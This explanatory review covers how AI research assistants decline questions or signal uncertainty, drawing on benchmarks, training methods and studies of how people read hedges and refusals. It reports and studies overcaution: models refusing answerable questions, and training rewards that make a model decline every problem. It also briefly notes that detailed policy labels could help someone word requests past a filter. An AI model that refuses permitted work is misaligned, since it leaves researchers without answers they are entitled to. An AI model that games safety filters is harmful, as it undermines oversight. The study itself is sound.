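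Wilcox and colleagues count every refusal in the first version as a mistake, because a right answer was on the list. That seems harsh, since a model that has never seen the paper and doesn't know the finding is right to decline. Much of Astra's 63% refusal rate may therefore be good judgement rather than over-refusal.

The second version is more worrying, because removing the right answer made the models decline only about five more questions per 100 on average, and the change was statistically significant only for Astra and Fable 5.1. The small change is partly expected, since a model that didn't know the right answer can't detect that it is missing. But Astra did know about a third of the answers. Without those options, it declined 11 more questions per 100 and gave 23 more wrong answers. It still declined 74 questions per 100 overall, but where it had known the answer, it seems to have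 chosen a wrong option about twice as often as it declined.

All eight models ran at high reasoning effort and declined between 0% and 63% of the questions, so a reasoning model doesn't necessarily answer everything. The test included no non-reasoning models for comparison, so it can't show whether reasoning training still reduces declining. Language models wrote and screened the questions, no Arctic scientist checked them, and some options marked wrong may be defensible.

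### Instructions and checks that need no training

A developer can start by telling the model when to decline. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's question, that described when a model shouldn't answer. Both ordinary and reasoning models then declined more of the unanswerable questions, with little increase in needless refusals. The researchers doubt that the prompt makes models better at reasoning about uncertainty.

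*Evaluating Abstention in Multimodal Reasoning Systems* (2026) shows that instructions only partly solve the problem for questions about images and documents. On one set of unanswerable questions, a strongly worded instruction raised the share that Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled correctly from 1.2% to 41.5%, and GPT-5's share from 4.9% to 37.2%, so both models still answered most of them. Adding a second model to verify the answers raised the share to between 75% and 92% for systems built on Claude, but those systems got only 36% to 40% of the answerable questions right.

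Liu and colleagues used their classifier to step in during the reasoning. It monitored the hidden states, and when they indicated that a problem was probably unsolvable, the system steered the model towards declining. These are the results on the flawed mathematics problems and their solvable counterparts:

| Model | Unsolvable problems declined | The same, with monitoring | Solvable problems right | The same, with monitoring |
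|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 60.9% | 62.0% | 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 73.9% | 69.7% | 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% | 74.3% | 70.4% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 75.3% | 60.9% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 78.2% | 66.6% | 65.0% |

Accuracy on solvable problems fell by at most about 2.5 points, which is small for such a large gain. But the method requires access to the model's hidden states, so developers building assistants on closed commercial models can't use it. Deleting a condition from a mathematics problem also leaves a more clear-cut gap than a literature search does, so the classifier might do much worse when the context holds three abstracts that are on topic but study different mice from those the user asked about.

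### Training on examples of declining

The most direct way to train a model to decline is to give it examples of declining. A developer collects questions, has the model answer each one several times, and notes which ones it usually gets wrong. They then pair those questions with a reply such as "I don't know", pair the others with their correct answers, and train the model to imitate both. For a scientific assistant, some of the examples should be questions with the key paper removed from the context.

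What the model learns depends heavily on which examples the developer includes. The first round of imitation training made Tülu 3 better at declining in most situations, but much worse when the question lacked a key detail. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few examples of that kind.

The examples also go out of date. They record what the model couldn't answer when the developer tested it, and later training may teach it some of those answers. If the developer reuses the old examples, the model learns to refuse questions it could now get right.

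### Rewarding calibrated confidence

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts instead of fixed examples. It tries a question several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, this trains the model to guess, just as an exam scored this way encourages students to guess.

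One alternative is to have the model state its confidence and to reward it for being accurate about that too. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, describe a method of this kind called RLCR, short for Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. With y = 1 for a right answer and y = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

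r = y − (y − q)²

The squared term is a penalty for the gap between the stated confidence and what happened.

| | States 90% | States 50% | States 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward if right | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Reward if wrong | −0.81 | −0.25 | −0.01 |
| Average, if half of such answers are right | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

A model that is right half the time gets the highest average reward by stating 50% confidence. For any model, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence, q, equals the true chance of being right, p, and that maximum is p². A model therefore can't raise its average reward by overstating its confidence, but it can by getting more answers right.

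A model trained with RLCR still answers every question. The developer sets a threshold afterwards and withholds answers whose stated confidence falls below it. Researchers could then choose their own thresholds, but only if the stated confidence remains accurate on questions unlike those in training.

### Ranking declining between right and wrong

A developer can also reward declining directly, by giving 1 for a right answer, t for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. This is the Kalai penalty on a different scale. With t = 0.4, a model can expect a higher score from answering than from declining only when it is more than 40% likely to be right.

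Arora and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning often fails with this reward. They first tried it on a small program that had to find its way through a maze or retreat to a safe square. The program soon retreated every time when the reward for retreating was 0.3 or more, and almost never retreated when it was 0.1. A 1.7-billion-parameter language model behaved the same way on mathematics problems. With t = 0.4, it ended up declining every problem in its training set.

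This extreme over-refusal arises when declining earns more than the model's average response. Suppose that early in training a model responds to a problem ten times, answering correctly once, declining five times and answering wrongly four times. With a reward of t = 0.4 for declining, the average reward is (1 + 5 × 0.4)/10 = 0.3. Declining earns more than this, so training makes it more likely, even though the model can sometimes solve the problem. As the model declines more, it has fewer correct answers to learn from. Once it declines almost every time, the updates become too small to get it answering again.

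GracefulRL, the method that Arora and colleagues propose, changes what the training maximises. For each problem it uses

(1 − t) × log P(right) + t × log(1 − P(wrong))

where P is the probability of each outcome. The logarithm of a number close to zero is a very large negative number, so a model that almost never gets a problem right pays heavily for it, however safely it declines.

The method divides credit among the attempts. The right answers share a credit of 1 − t, and all attempts that weren't wrong share a credit of t. In the example, the one right answer gets 0.6 plus a sixth of 0.4, or about 0.67, and each refusal gets about 0.07. Refusals are now slightly below the ten-attempt average of 0.1, so declining becomes less likely. If five attempts had declined and the other five had been wrong, each refusal would have received 0.08, above the average of 0.04. The model therefore learns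 to decline mainly the problems it never solves.

Arora and colleagues trained one model at five levels of t and paired each level with an instruction, ranging from always attempting an answer to being careful and avoiding guesses. Users can then choose how cautious the model is by changing the instruction. On AIME, a set of hard competition problems, a four-billion-parameter model answered 79.1% of problems wrongly at the least cautious setting and 8.9% at the most cautious. The share it answered correctly fell by 3.1 percentage points between those settings.

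That is a loss of only a few percentage points, but the model had at most 20.9% of the problems right before, so it lost at least one in seven of its correct answers. It also remained overconfident. The most cautious setting used t = 0.8, which corresponds to a penalty of 4 points per wrong answer. At most 17.8% of its replies were right and 8.9% were wrong, for a score of at best 17.8 − 4 × 8.9, or about −18. Under that penalty, it would have done better to decline every problem. AIME is probably harder than most of its training problems, which may be why it was not cautious enough.

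The model also became better at declining outside mathematics. On AbstentionBench, its average F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and needless refusals, was 0.472 at t = 0.2 and 0.677 at t = 0.8. A standard instruction-trained model of the same size scored 0.590. So reinforcement learning on mathematics can make a model better at declining when the reward gives credit for refusals, even though Kirichenko and colleagues blamed this kind of training for making models worse at it. The result is also the most direct support for Kalai and colleagues' account, because changing the reward changed how often the model guessed.

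In mathematics tests, GracefulRL gave more correct answers than RLCR at the same error rate. The team that invented GracefulRL ran the comparison on two small models, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. The same settings may not work for a model the size of GPT-6 Astra.

Both methods also need a program that can tell right answers from wrong ones. This is easy for a competition problem whose answer is a single number. For the compound K question, the program would have to determine that three studies of young mice don't justify an answer about old ones, and current models don't do this reliably. A developer could avoid the need for that judgement by starting with questions that a known paper answers and removing the paper from half of them, much as OpenAI did with images. The model would then learn to detect a missing source, but not a poor study.

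## How people read uncertainty and refusals

Training a model to decline or to state its confidence helps researchers only if they act differently as a result. In the earlier comparison of flagging and declining, declining became the better option once half of readers ignored the flag, so how real readers behave matters a great deal. Several experiments have measured this behaviour, mostly with members of the public.

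### Doubt expressed in words

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 online workers eight yes/no medical questions. Participants could use any source, and three of the four groups also saw replies from a fictional search assistant that was right on four questions and wrong on four. One of these three groups saw no expressions of doubt. For the other two, a random half of the replies opened with doubt, worded in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") and impersonally for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems…").

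| Group | Gave the same answer as the assistant | Answered correctly | Wish to use the assistant (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant without warnings | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| First-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No assistant | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

First-person doubt made people agree with the assistant less and answer correctly more often. Impersonal doubt had smaller effects that could be chance.

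Because the assistant was right on exactly half of the questions, we can also roughly estimate from these averages how often people followed its wrong answers. They followed about 67% of them without warnings and 52% with first-person warnings. People with no assistant got the same questions wrong about 34% of the time, so the first-person warnings prevented a little under half of the extra errors that the wrong answers caused. People still accepted about 95% or more of the assistant's right answers.

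The researchers placed the warnings at random, so the warnings couldn't have shown readers which answers were wrong. In the first-person group, people did about as well on replies without a warning (73.6% correct) as on replies with one (75.7%). They seem to have become warier of the assistant in general. Warnings that tracked the assistant's accuracy should work better. General wariness helps when half the answers are wrong, but it would catch far fewer errors in an assistant that was nearly always right.

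*I'm not sure* can also keep nearly all readers from relying on an answer. In a trivia task from *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer only 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". Kim and colleagues' first-person group, however, still agreed with 73% of the doubtful medical replies, probably because those replies went on to give an explanation with links, while the trivia task used template phrases rather than real model output. A scientific assistant's answers are much more like the medical replies, so a hedge at the start of a paragraph with citations probably won't stop many readers from accepting what follows.

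### What readers go by without a warning

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people can judge an answer from its text alone. Each of 301 Americans saw 40 answers, either to multiple-choice questions on academic subjects or to trivia questions, and estimated the chance that each was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old models.

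Readers were barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing. The models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78 on the same answers, so they contained useful information that was missing from the models' explanations. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write versions of each explanation that sounded unsure, fairly sure or sure, and that were long, short or just a statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". Readers trusted the unsure versions less, as they should. But they also trusted long explanations more than short ones, even though the extra text didn't help them spot errors (their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, a difference that could be chance).

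This should worry people who build literature tools, because the tools are designed to give long answers. A careful paragraph on why three mouse studies are weak evidence for a claim could leave a reader more confident in that claim than a single sentence of doubt would. However, the longest explanations in the experiment had a median length of only 115 words, so we can only guess at the effect of a full review.

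To estimate what would happen if a model's wording matched its internal confidence, Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at the cases in which the two happened to match. Readers' estimates became more accurate, and readers got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. Across these experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model was right in 39% of the same cases.

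Scientists may differ most from these participants in judging the model's answers, because they often know the subject and can open the cited paper. Participants who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly were no better at this, but a high self-rating isn't the same as training in the field.

### Declining compared with showing a doubtful answer

An assistant that is unsure can withhold its answer or show it with a warning. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) compared these two choices using photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti, many of which contain no animal. An AI system sorted the easy photographs and deferred on the rest, leaving the decision to a person.

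The researchers showed 80 of the deferred photographs to 198 people, who had to say whether each one showed an animal. Each person saw 20 photographs with each of four messages. The table gives their accuracy. The two approximate figures follow from the averages in the paper.

| | AI's prediction hidden | AI's prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No mention that the AI deferred | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
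| "AI model deferred" | 61.9% | about 59% |

The lower-left message corresponds to declining, and the lower-right one to a flagged answer. Declining did better by about three percentage points. Bondi and colleagues think that people who knew the AI had deferred assumed the photograph was hard and concentrated more.

The prediction did harm because people and the AI tended to fail on the same photographs. When the AI was wrong, seeing its prediction (without the note about deferring) lowered people's accuracy by 8.7 points. When it was right, the prediction raised their accuracy by only 5.1 points, since they would have got most of those photographs right anyway. If p is the share of predictions that are right, showing them helps on balance when

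5.1 × p > 8.7 × (1 − p)

This holds when p is above 0.63. The researchers chose photographs so that the AI was right on exactly half of them. Across all the photographs it deferred on, the AI was right about 58% of the time, which is still too low. The invented "low" flag for compound K covered answers that are right 50% to 65% of the time, and nearly all of that range is also below 0.63.

The threshold will be different in other tasks because it depends on how good people are without help and on whether they make the same mistakes as the AI. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their result would hold for other data, other uses of AI or people with more expertise. They also gave the survey to two experts who work with the Serengeti photographs. Both did better when they knew the AI had deferred, but the four messages didn't affect them in quite the same way as they did the public.

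### When silence looks like a "no"

Clinicians are closer to scientists than online volunteers are, because their work involves weighing evidence. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested 259 clinicians on written cases of patients in hospital with severe breathing trouble. These patients can have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination, and each condition has its own treatment.

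Every clinician first treated three patients without AI, then six with it. One group saw an AI model's scores for all three conditions, including the wrong ones. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong scores, but still saw the remaining scores. The figures cover the conditions for which the model withheld its score or would have withheld it.

| | No AI | Wrong scores visible | Model deferred |
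|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Wrong scores clearly made even professionals' decisions worse. Deferring instead of showing a wrong score undid the rise in unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they had without AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some took the missing score to mean that the patient didn't have the condition. The clinicians in this group had to tick a box saying that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" before continuing with the survey, so one explanation at the start wasn't enough to prevent this. The visible scores may also have drawn attention to the other conditions.

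A scientific assistant could easily cause the same mistake. If it reports that compound K improves memory and extends lifespan in young mice but declines to say anything about liver damage, a reader might conclude that the compound doesn't harm the liver, when nobody has checked. Bondi and colleagues' volunteers never saw a partial answer like this, because the AI made only one prediction for each photograph.

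Clinicians who have used a decision tool before may miss fewer treatments when a model defers. Among those who had never used one in their practice, the rate of missed treatments was 13 percentage points higher when the model deferred than when they had no AI. Among those who had, it was only two points higher. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians.

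The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may explain some of the later errors. The researchers also compared each AI group with the clinicians' unaided work but report no test of one AI group against the other, so the gain from 50% to 55% is less certain than it looks.

### An available answer displaces "I don't know"

Seeing an AI's answer seems to make people much less likely to decline to answer a question themselves. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could leave any question unanswered. The researchers chose these questions because their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got them wrong.

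In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, and people who could ask the AI declined 6%. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. In three further experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Participants | Declined, no money at stake: without AI / with AI | Declined, money at stake: without AI / with AI |
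|---|---|---|---|
| First | 314 | 36% / 6% | – |
| Replication | 310 | 44% / 3% | – |
| With confidence ratings | 812 | 17% / 1% | 21% / 2% |
| With a reminder of the stakes at every question | 843 | 32% / 2% | 41% / 8% |
| AI advice appears automatically | 853 | 35% / 1% | 39% / 7% |

The effect appeared every time, including when people hadn't asked for the advice. With no money at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with AI got 9.2%, so its advice must have led some of them away from correct answers. Meanwhile, their average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

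Financial incentives made people somewhat more careful. They asked the AI less often and got more answers right, but they still declined to answer far less often than was in their interest. In the experiment with reminders, people with AI lost about six cents per question on average, compared with about half a cent for people without it.

Marcoccia and colleagues seem to go too far in arguing that following wrong advice can't count as sensible delegation. Participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had picked questions to defeat the AI, and anyone used to assistants that are usually right had some reason to trust this one. The experiments do show that people who would otherwise have admitted ignorance will accept a wrong answer if the AI offers one. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't tested how much less often people would decline to answer if the AI were usually right.

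The AI in these experiments also never declined to answer or attached a warning, so a developer can't tell from the results whether more people would say "I can't answer this" if the assistant said it first. IBM Think, which interviewed Capraro about the preprint, likewise notes that the experiments included no safeguards such as uncertainty labels or links to sources.

### How little of the evidence comes from scientists

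The experiments by Kim, Steyvers, Bondi, Jabbour, Marcoccia and their colleagues had about 4,300 participants in total, and none set out to recruit working scientists. The closest to working scientists were the 259 clinicians and the two Serengeti experts. No participant had to judge a scientific literature, and no language model declined a research question.

Evidence of scientists' own views comes mostly from interviews. For *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published in November 2026, Ai2 interviewed 17 researchers in the natural, applied and social sciences, drawn from a network it had built through earlier surveys. Several said they check AI answers against the original papers. They worried about confident replies with subtle errors, and about tools that retrieve only studies that support a favoured hypothesis. Ai2 groups their concerns about trust under validation, privacy,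 objectivity, accountability and transparency. It also concludes that researchers may need to know which sources an assistant left out.

These scientists sound like ideal readers of a confidence flag, as do the mostly academic participants in the study that UT iSchool described. But people's accounts of their own checking aren't very reliable. Kim and colleagues' participants said they had read the assistant's linked sources for 64% to 72% of answers, while the researchers recorded a click on a link for only 31% to 35%, though some people may have read just the titles of the links. Seventeen interviews can't establish how often researchers check, because they don't record what the scientists do when they are busy.

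It also remains unclear how analysts in high-stakes work use a model's statements of uncertainty, according to *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025), which sets out a plan to interview some of them.

Expertise may or may not help people use what an assistant tells them about its uncertainty. A neuroscientist who reads "all three studies tested young mice" knows why that matters and where to look next, while most of Steyvers and colleagues' participants would not. But the clinicians were experts too, and wrong scores still lowered their accuracy by 12 percentage points.

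### Whether refusals drive people to a less careful tool

A researcher who is refused an answer may take the question to an assistant that answers everything. If that assistant gives a bad answer, the refusal has prevented no error, and the careful assistant may have lost a user. This is the main practical objection to declining, and some evidence supports it.

Kim and colleagues found that first-person expressions of doubt lowered people's wish to use the assistant from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. One participant complained that it was "very non-committal in its answers". People in that group also reported doing their own web search for 34% of the doubtful replies, compared with 23% of the other replies. Marcoccia and colleagues' participants asked the AI for advice on more than five of the six questions when no money was at stake, which suggests that many people would use a second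 assistant if one were easily available. Developers seem to expect users to dislike refusals, or at least act as if they do. Yona and colleagues observe that most leading models rarely refuse and make more errors as a result, but this doesn't show whether users would leave if the models refused more often.

Other results weaken the objection. Impersonal doubt didn't lower people's wish to use the assistant, and neither kind of doubt changed how trustworthy they thought it was. People can also do better by going elsewhere. In Kim and colleagues' study, participants with no assistant nearly always searched the web themselves. They were right more often than those whose assistant gave no warnings (74.2% against 63.9%) and took less time per question (about 1.6 minutes against 2.1). The fall in people's wish to use the assistant was measured after a single session, with warnings given at random.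 An assistant whose doubts were usually justified might gain trust over months of use, as the scientists' worry about confident errors would suggest.

None of these experiments counted how many people took a declined question to another AI assistant. The earlier cost model at least shows how many would have to do so before declining became the worse choice. With the same penalty of c = 4 for a wrong answer and an even chance of being right, a plain answer is worth −1.5 and a flagged answer that half of readers ignore is worth −0.6. If a share w of users respond to a refusal by going to another tool and believing whatever it tells them, the value of declining depends on how good that tool is:

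| Accuracy of the other tool on such questions | Value of declining | Declining beats flagging if | Declining beats a plain answer if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.5 × w | w is below 40% | w is below 100% |
| 18% | −3.1 × w | w is below 19% | w is below 48% |

The second row uses roughly the accuracy of GPT-5.4 on the LitQA2 biology questions without a search tool. If the alternative is as good as the careful assistant, a plain answer is never the better choice, no matter how many users leave. If the alternative is much worse, a flagged answer is better than a refusal even when only one user in five leaves.

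The table doesn't account for what people learn from one assistant before they switch to another. A researcher who has read that all the available studies used young mice can ask the next assistant about this limitation, and may notice if its confident answer is based on the same three abstracts. A bare "I can't answer" gives the researcher nothing to check the second answer against.

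## Design choices that make uncertainty and refusal clear

After a refusal, a researcher has to decide whether to look for a paper, rephrase the question, apply for access or give up. To decide well, they need to know what kind of refusal it is, the reason for it, what the assistant searched, what is missing and what would change the outcome. A bare "I can't answer" about compound K gives them none of this. The middle column of the table, read from top to bottom, gives a refusal that covers all five points.

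| Element | Text of the new refusal | What the researcher can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Kind | "Declined: not enough evidence." | Rule out a policy block |
| Reason | "The three studies I found tested only young mice." | Judge whether the age gap matters for their work |
| What the assistant searched | "I searched Europe PMC for compound K under both its names and read three abstracts. I couldn't open the full papers." | Avoid repeating the same search |
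| What is missing | "I need memory results from mice older than 18 months." | Know what to look for |
| What would change the outcome | "If you send me a study or your own data with such results, I can answer. The three full papers may also include an older group." | Decide whether to go on |

The new refusal takes perhaps 20 seconds longer to read than the bare one. The same five elements also work for a policy refusal. If a filter blocked the question before any search began, the third line should be "I searched nothing".

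### Flags on claims and flags on answers

A single confidence flag for a whole answer is quick to read but hard to define. If a literature summary makes 20 independent claims, each 95% likely to be right, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The assistant could honestly mark it "95%" or "36%", depending on whether the flag refers to a typical claim or to the whole answer.

A flag on each claim avoids that ambiguity and shows the researcher where to start checking. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) argue for this level of detail because they find ordinary citations too coarse for careful scholarly checking. Their interface links claims to evidence. They list unsupported claims and omissions among the subtle errors in AI answers. Flags can expose unsupported claims but not omissions, because a missing finding has no sentence to flag.

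Too many flags may also lead readers to ignore them. Suppose 15 of the 20 claims are 95% likely to be right, the other five are 60% likely, and the researcher has time to check five. The summary contains 2.75 errors on average. If the assistant flags only the five doubtful claims, the researcher will check those and find two errors on average. If it prints a percentage after every claim, a researcher who reads them all can still pick out the lowest five, but one who has stopped reading them and checks five claims at random will find only about 0.7 errors on average.

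Flagging fewer claims also has a drawback: 0.75 errors remain among the unflagged claims, and readers may assume that someone has verified those claims. It is hard to say how many flags are too many, since Kim and colleagues didn't vary the share of replies that carried warnings. Until someone does, a reasonable default is to flag only the doubtful claims that the conclusion depends on and to show the other scores on request.

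### Partial answers and adjustable thresholds

A partial answer gives the researcher whatever the evidence supports, such as a result in young mice. Readers may take the missing part as a "no", as some clinicians seem to have done when an AI model withheld a score. The assistant can reduce this risk by naming each part it isn't answering, for example "I did not find any studies of liver damage".

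Leaving a blank is riskier. Covidence, software for systematic reviews, uses AI to suggest details such as a study's sample size. When it has no suggestion, the field looks like any other empty field, so a reviewer can't tell whether the paper omits the figure or the software missed it. This probably does little harm in Covidence, where the reviewer has to complete the form anyway, but a blank in a finished summary would be much easier to misread.

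The developer also has to decide who sets the confidence threshold. Elicit's *High Accuracy Columns* describes a fixed threshold in a literature tool that extracts details from papers into a table. The tool puts a check mark beside an answer when its model is at least 90% certain, and flags answers with low confidence. By the earlier cost model, a mark at 90% suits someone for whom a mistake is ten times as bad as having to check the answer, provided the stated certainty is calibrated. For someone copying doses into a trial protocol, a mistake might be 100 times as bad, in which case the mark should start at 99%.

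With a fixed threshold, the mark means the same thing to everyone on a team, and the developer has only one setting to test. An adjustable threshold fits the work better, but most people will probably never change it, and two colleagues with different settings may get different replies to the same question. A developer could set a default, let researchers change it, and show the current setting beside each result.

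### Fixing the reason before writing the reply

Reasons for refusal or uncertainty are easy to count when they come from a fixed list, and a developer can attach a remedy to each. Tax software does something similar. Thomson Reuters' *Low confidence data and Action Needed items* lists missing information separately from data that the AI extracted with low confidence, which it tells the user to check against the source document. Elicit gives a reason for each paper it excludes from a systematic review, lets the researcher override it, and puts the totals in the final report.

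A fixed list of refusal codes is unlikely to include a reason as specific as "the mice were too young", and models tend to choose a catch-all such as "missing information" when another code fits better. Free text can be specific, but the model may write a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the refusal. An assistant can combine the two by choosing a code and then writing one sentence that names the missing item.

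PassiveQA, which Baidya published in April 2026, works in roughly this order. A small language model called the planner receives the question, a list of what is known and missing, and related facts from a knowledge graph, a network of named things and the relations between them. It chooses whether to answer, ask or decline, and a separate prompt then produces the reply. If the planner declines, ordinary program code picks one of three reasons:

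- The question is too vague.
- The graph covers the topic but has no link to this particular question.
- The required facts are absent altogether.

A language model writes the refusal only after the planner has decided to decline, using the reason it was given. This makes mistakes easier to trace, because a wrong decision comes from the planner and a badly worded reply comes from the prompt used to write the refusal.

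Before training the planner, Baidya tested three versions that relied on search and prompts, using 900 questions split equally between the three actions:

| Version | Right action chosen | Asked when it should | Declined when it should | Questions answered | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search and answer | 34.0% | 2.0% | 26.0% | 67.3% | 42.7% |
| Improved search | 34.0% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 78.7% | 51.7% |
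| Rules that choose the action before writing | 38.0% | 40.0% | 13.3% | 54.0% | 33.8% |

Better search alone led the model to answer more questions and hallucinate more answers. The rules lowered the hallucination rate, but perhaps only because they let fewer answers through. If that rate is a share of all questions, 63% to 66% of the answers given were hallucinated in every version.

The trained planner declined in 58.1% of the cases where it should have. Baidya compares this with 13.3% for the rules, although the simplest version reached 26%. In the paper's summary, Baidya also credits the planner with reducing hallucinations to 33.8%, but the body of the paper gives that figure for the rules. The planner was also tested on a different set of questions, which may have contained a clue about whether to answer. When Baidya prepared the data, every question that the system should answer was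 given an empty list of missing items. A deployed assistant would have to work out what was missing itself.

The planner chose the right action for 78.4% of single questions but only 25.6% of questions that came later in a conversation, which is worse than picking one of the three actions at random. Baidya blames a length limit that cut off the earlier turns. This is a serious weakness in a system meant to ask questions, since the user's replies are always later turns.

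Baidya reports that every clarifying question was properly formed, but a properly formed question isn't necessarily useful. In one training example, the user asks how an album sold, and the model answer is "Regarding album: could you specify sales performance?", which asks the user for the very thing they wanted to know. In another case, the graph contained Iceland's location and nickname, the planner treated this as enough to answer a question about the country's GDP, and the system invented a figure. It could make the same mistake with compound K. Settling the reason first is still a good idea, but these results don't show that PassiveQA gives the right reason.

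### Reporting the search

If an assistant lists the search terms and databases it used, a researcher can spot a missing synonym at once, but the list can also make a narrow search look thorough. Causaly, which sells a research tool for the life sciences, gives an example in *When Does Agentic AI Know It Has Searched Enough Resources?* A scientist asks for promising drug targets in lupus, and the evidence lies in at least six areas, including human genetics and proteins in urine. An answer with a dozen genuine citations might cover only two of them.

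A report organised by the parts of the question would show such gaps more clearly than a count of papers. For compound K, it might read, "Memory in young mice: three studies. Memory in old mice: none found. Liver damage: not searched." This takes more work, because the assistant has to identify the parts before it searches. Any part it overlooks will also be missing from the report.

Dong, Lin and Ding (2026), in *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning*, describe a search loop that could supply much of the information for this report. A language model splits the question into smaller ones and retrieves five documents for each. It labels each document "supportive", "contextual" (useful background) or "irrelevant", adds a summary, the relevant evidence and a confidence score, and puts the result in a shared pool. The model then checks whether the pool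 is sufficient. If it isn't, the model writes a new query based on gaps, conflicts and unsuccessful searches.

For compound K, the loop would probably label the three abstracts "contextual", record that none covers old mice, and search again for "aged mice". It can stop early if it finds enough evidence to answer. It declines only after the last allowed round, if important parts of the question still lack support and recent searches have returned mostly irrelevant documents. An unanswerable question therefore always takes the maximum number of rounds.

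The April 2026 paper tests the loop on 2,000 questions from each of five general-knowledge sets, using GPT-4.1-mini. The table shows how often the reply contained the right answer:

| Question set | Best of the six comparison methods | Loop, up to five rounds | Loop, up to six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 69.1% | 71.7% | 72.0% |
| ASQA | 47.0% | 49.5% | 49.9% |
| Natural Questions | 47.9% | 53.6% | 53.7% |
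| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 51.3% | 65.1% | 64.5% |
| HotpotQA | 50.5% | 60.8% | 61.0% |

The largest gains were on the last two sets, whose questions require facts from several documents. A sixth round hardly changed the results, which supports limiting the number of rounds. When Dong and colleagues discarded irrelevant documents instead of keeping a record of them, accuracy fell by about 4.5 percentage points on both sets they tried. An assistant that declines to answer could use that record to show what it had read and ruled out.

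However, the paper doesn't report how often the loop declined or whether it was right to. Its scoring gives a justified refusal no more credit than a wrong answer, so we can't tell from the table whether the stopping rule works. A search can also stop helping because the assistant can't access the relevant papers. Lecoq, who used Claude Science for literature reviews, told Mackenzie that it couldn't access paywalled papers. If an assistant finds the title of a promising paper but can't open it, it should include the title in its refusal, because the researcher's library may have a copy.

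### Labels for readers and programs

If an assistant labels policy refusals separately from questions it declines for lack of evidence, researchers can see whether more evidence could help. But a detailed policy label may help someone who means harm find wording that gets past the filter, and a wrong label could be worse than none. A broad category, such as "biology safety rule", seems a fair compromise, since an honest researcher would know to stop searching for papers and the label would reveal little about how the filter works.

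Labels matter even more when no person reads the reply. An assistant may split a literature review among several agents (programs that each handle part of the task) and combine their results. If one agent declines to report on liver damage and the next agent receives only its text, the refusal can disappear from the final review. To prevent this, the developer can attach a status that programs can read to each agent's reply.

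According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, when a safety filter stops a reply, Anthropic's developer interface gives the reply the status "refusal", usually with a policy category and a short explanation. But when the model itself refuses, the refusal arrives as ordinary text. A program that checks only the status would miss these refusals, along with most cases where the model declines for lack of evidence.

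Even a labelled refusal is easy to overlook. In an example from Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the refusal counts as a successful response with empty content. In a batch of requests, it is marked "succeeded". An agent that collects text from successful replies could mistake the empty reply for "no findings". Anthropic warns developers to track refusals separately and recommends sending refused requests to another model instead of showing the user a refusal. This often gets the researcher an answer, but the final report should record which model wrote that answer.

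Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* documents a set of task states for A2A, a protocol that lets one agent assign work to another. Most of the responses a scientific assistant can give have a rough equivalent:

| Response | Closest A2A state | What the state leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | Input required | Which item the agent needs |
| Declining | Completed or rejected | "Completed" hides the missing answer, and "rejected" hides the reason |
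| Policy refusal | Rejected | Whether a rule or a lack of evidence was responsible |
| Broken search tool | Failed | Which tool broke |

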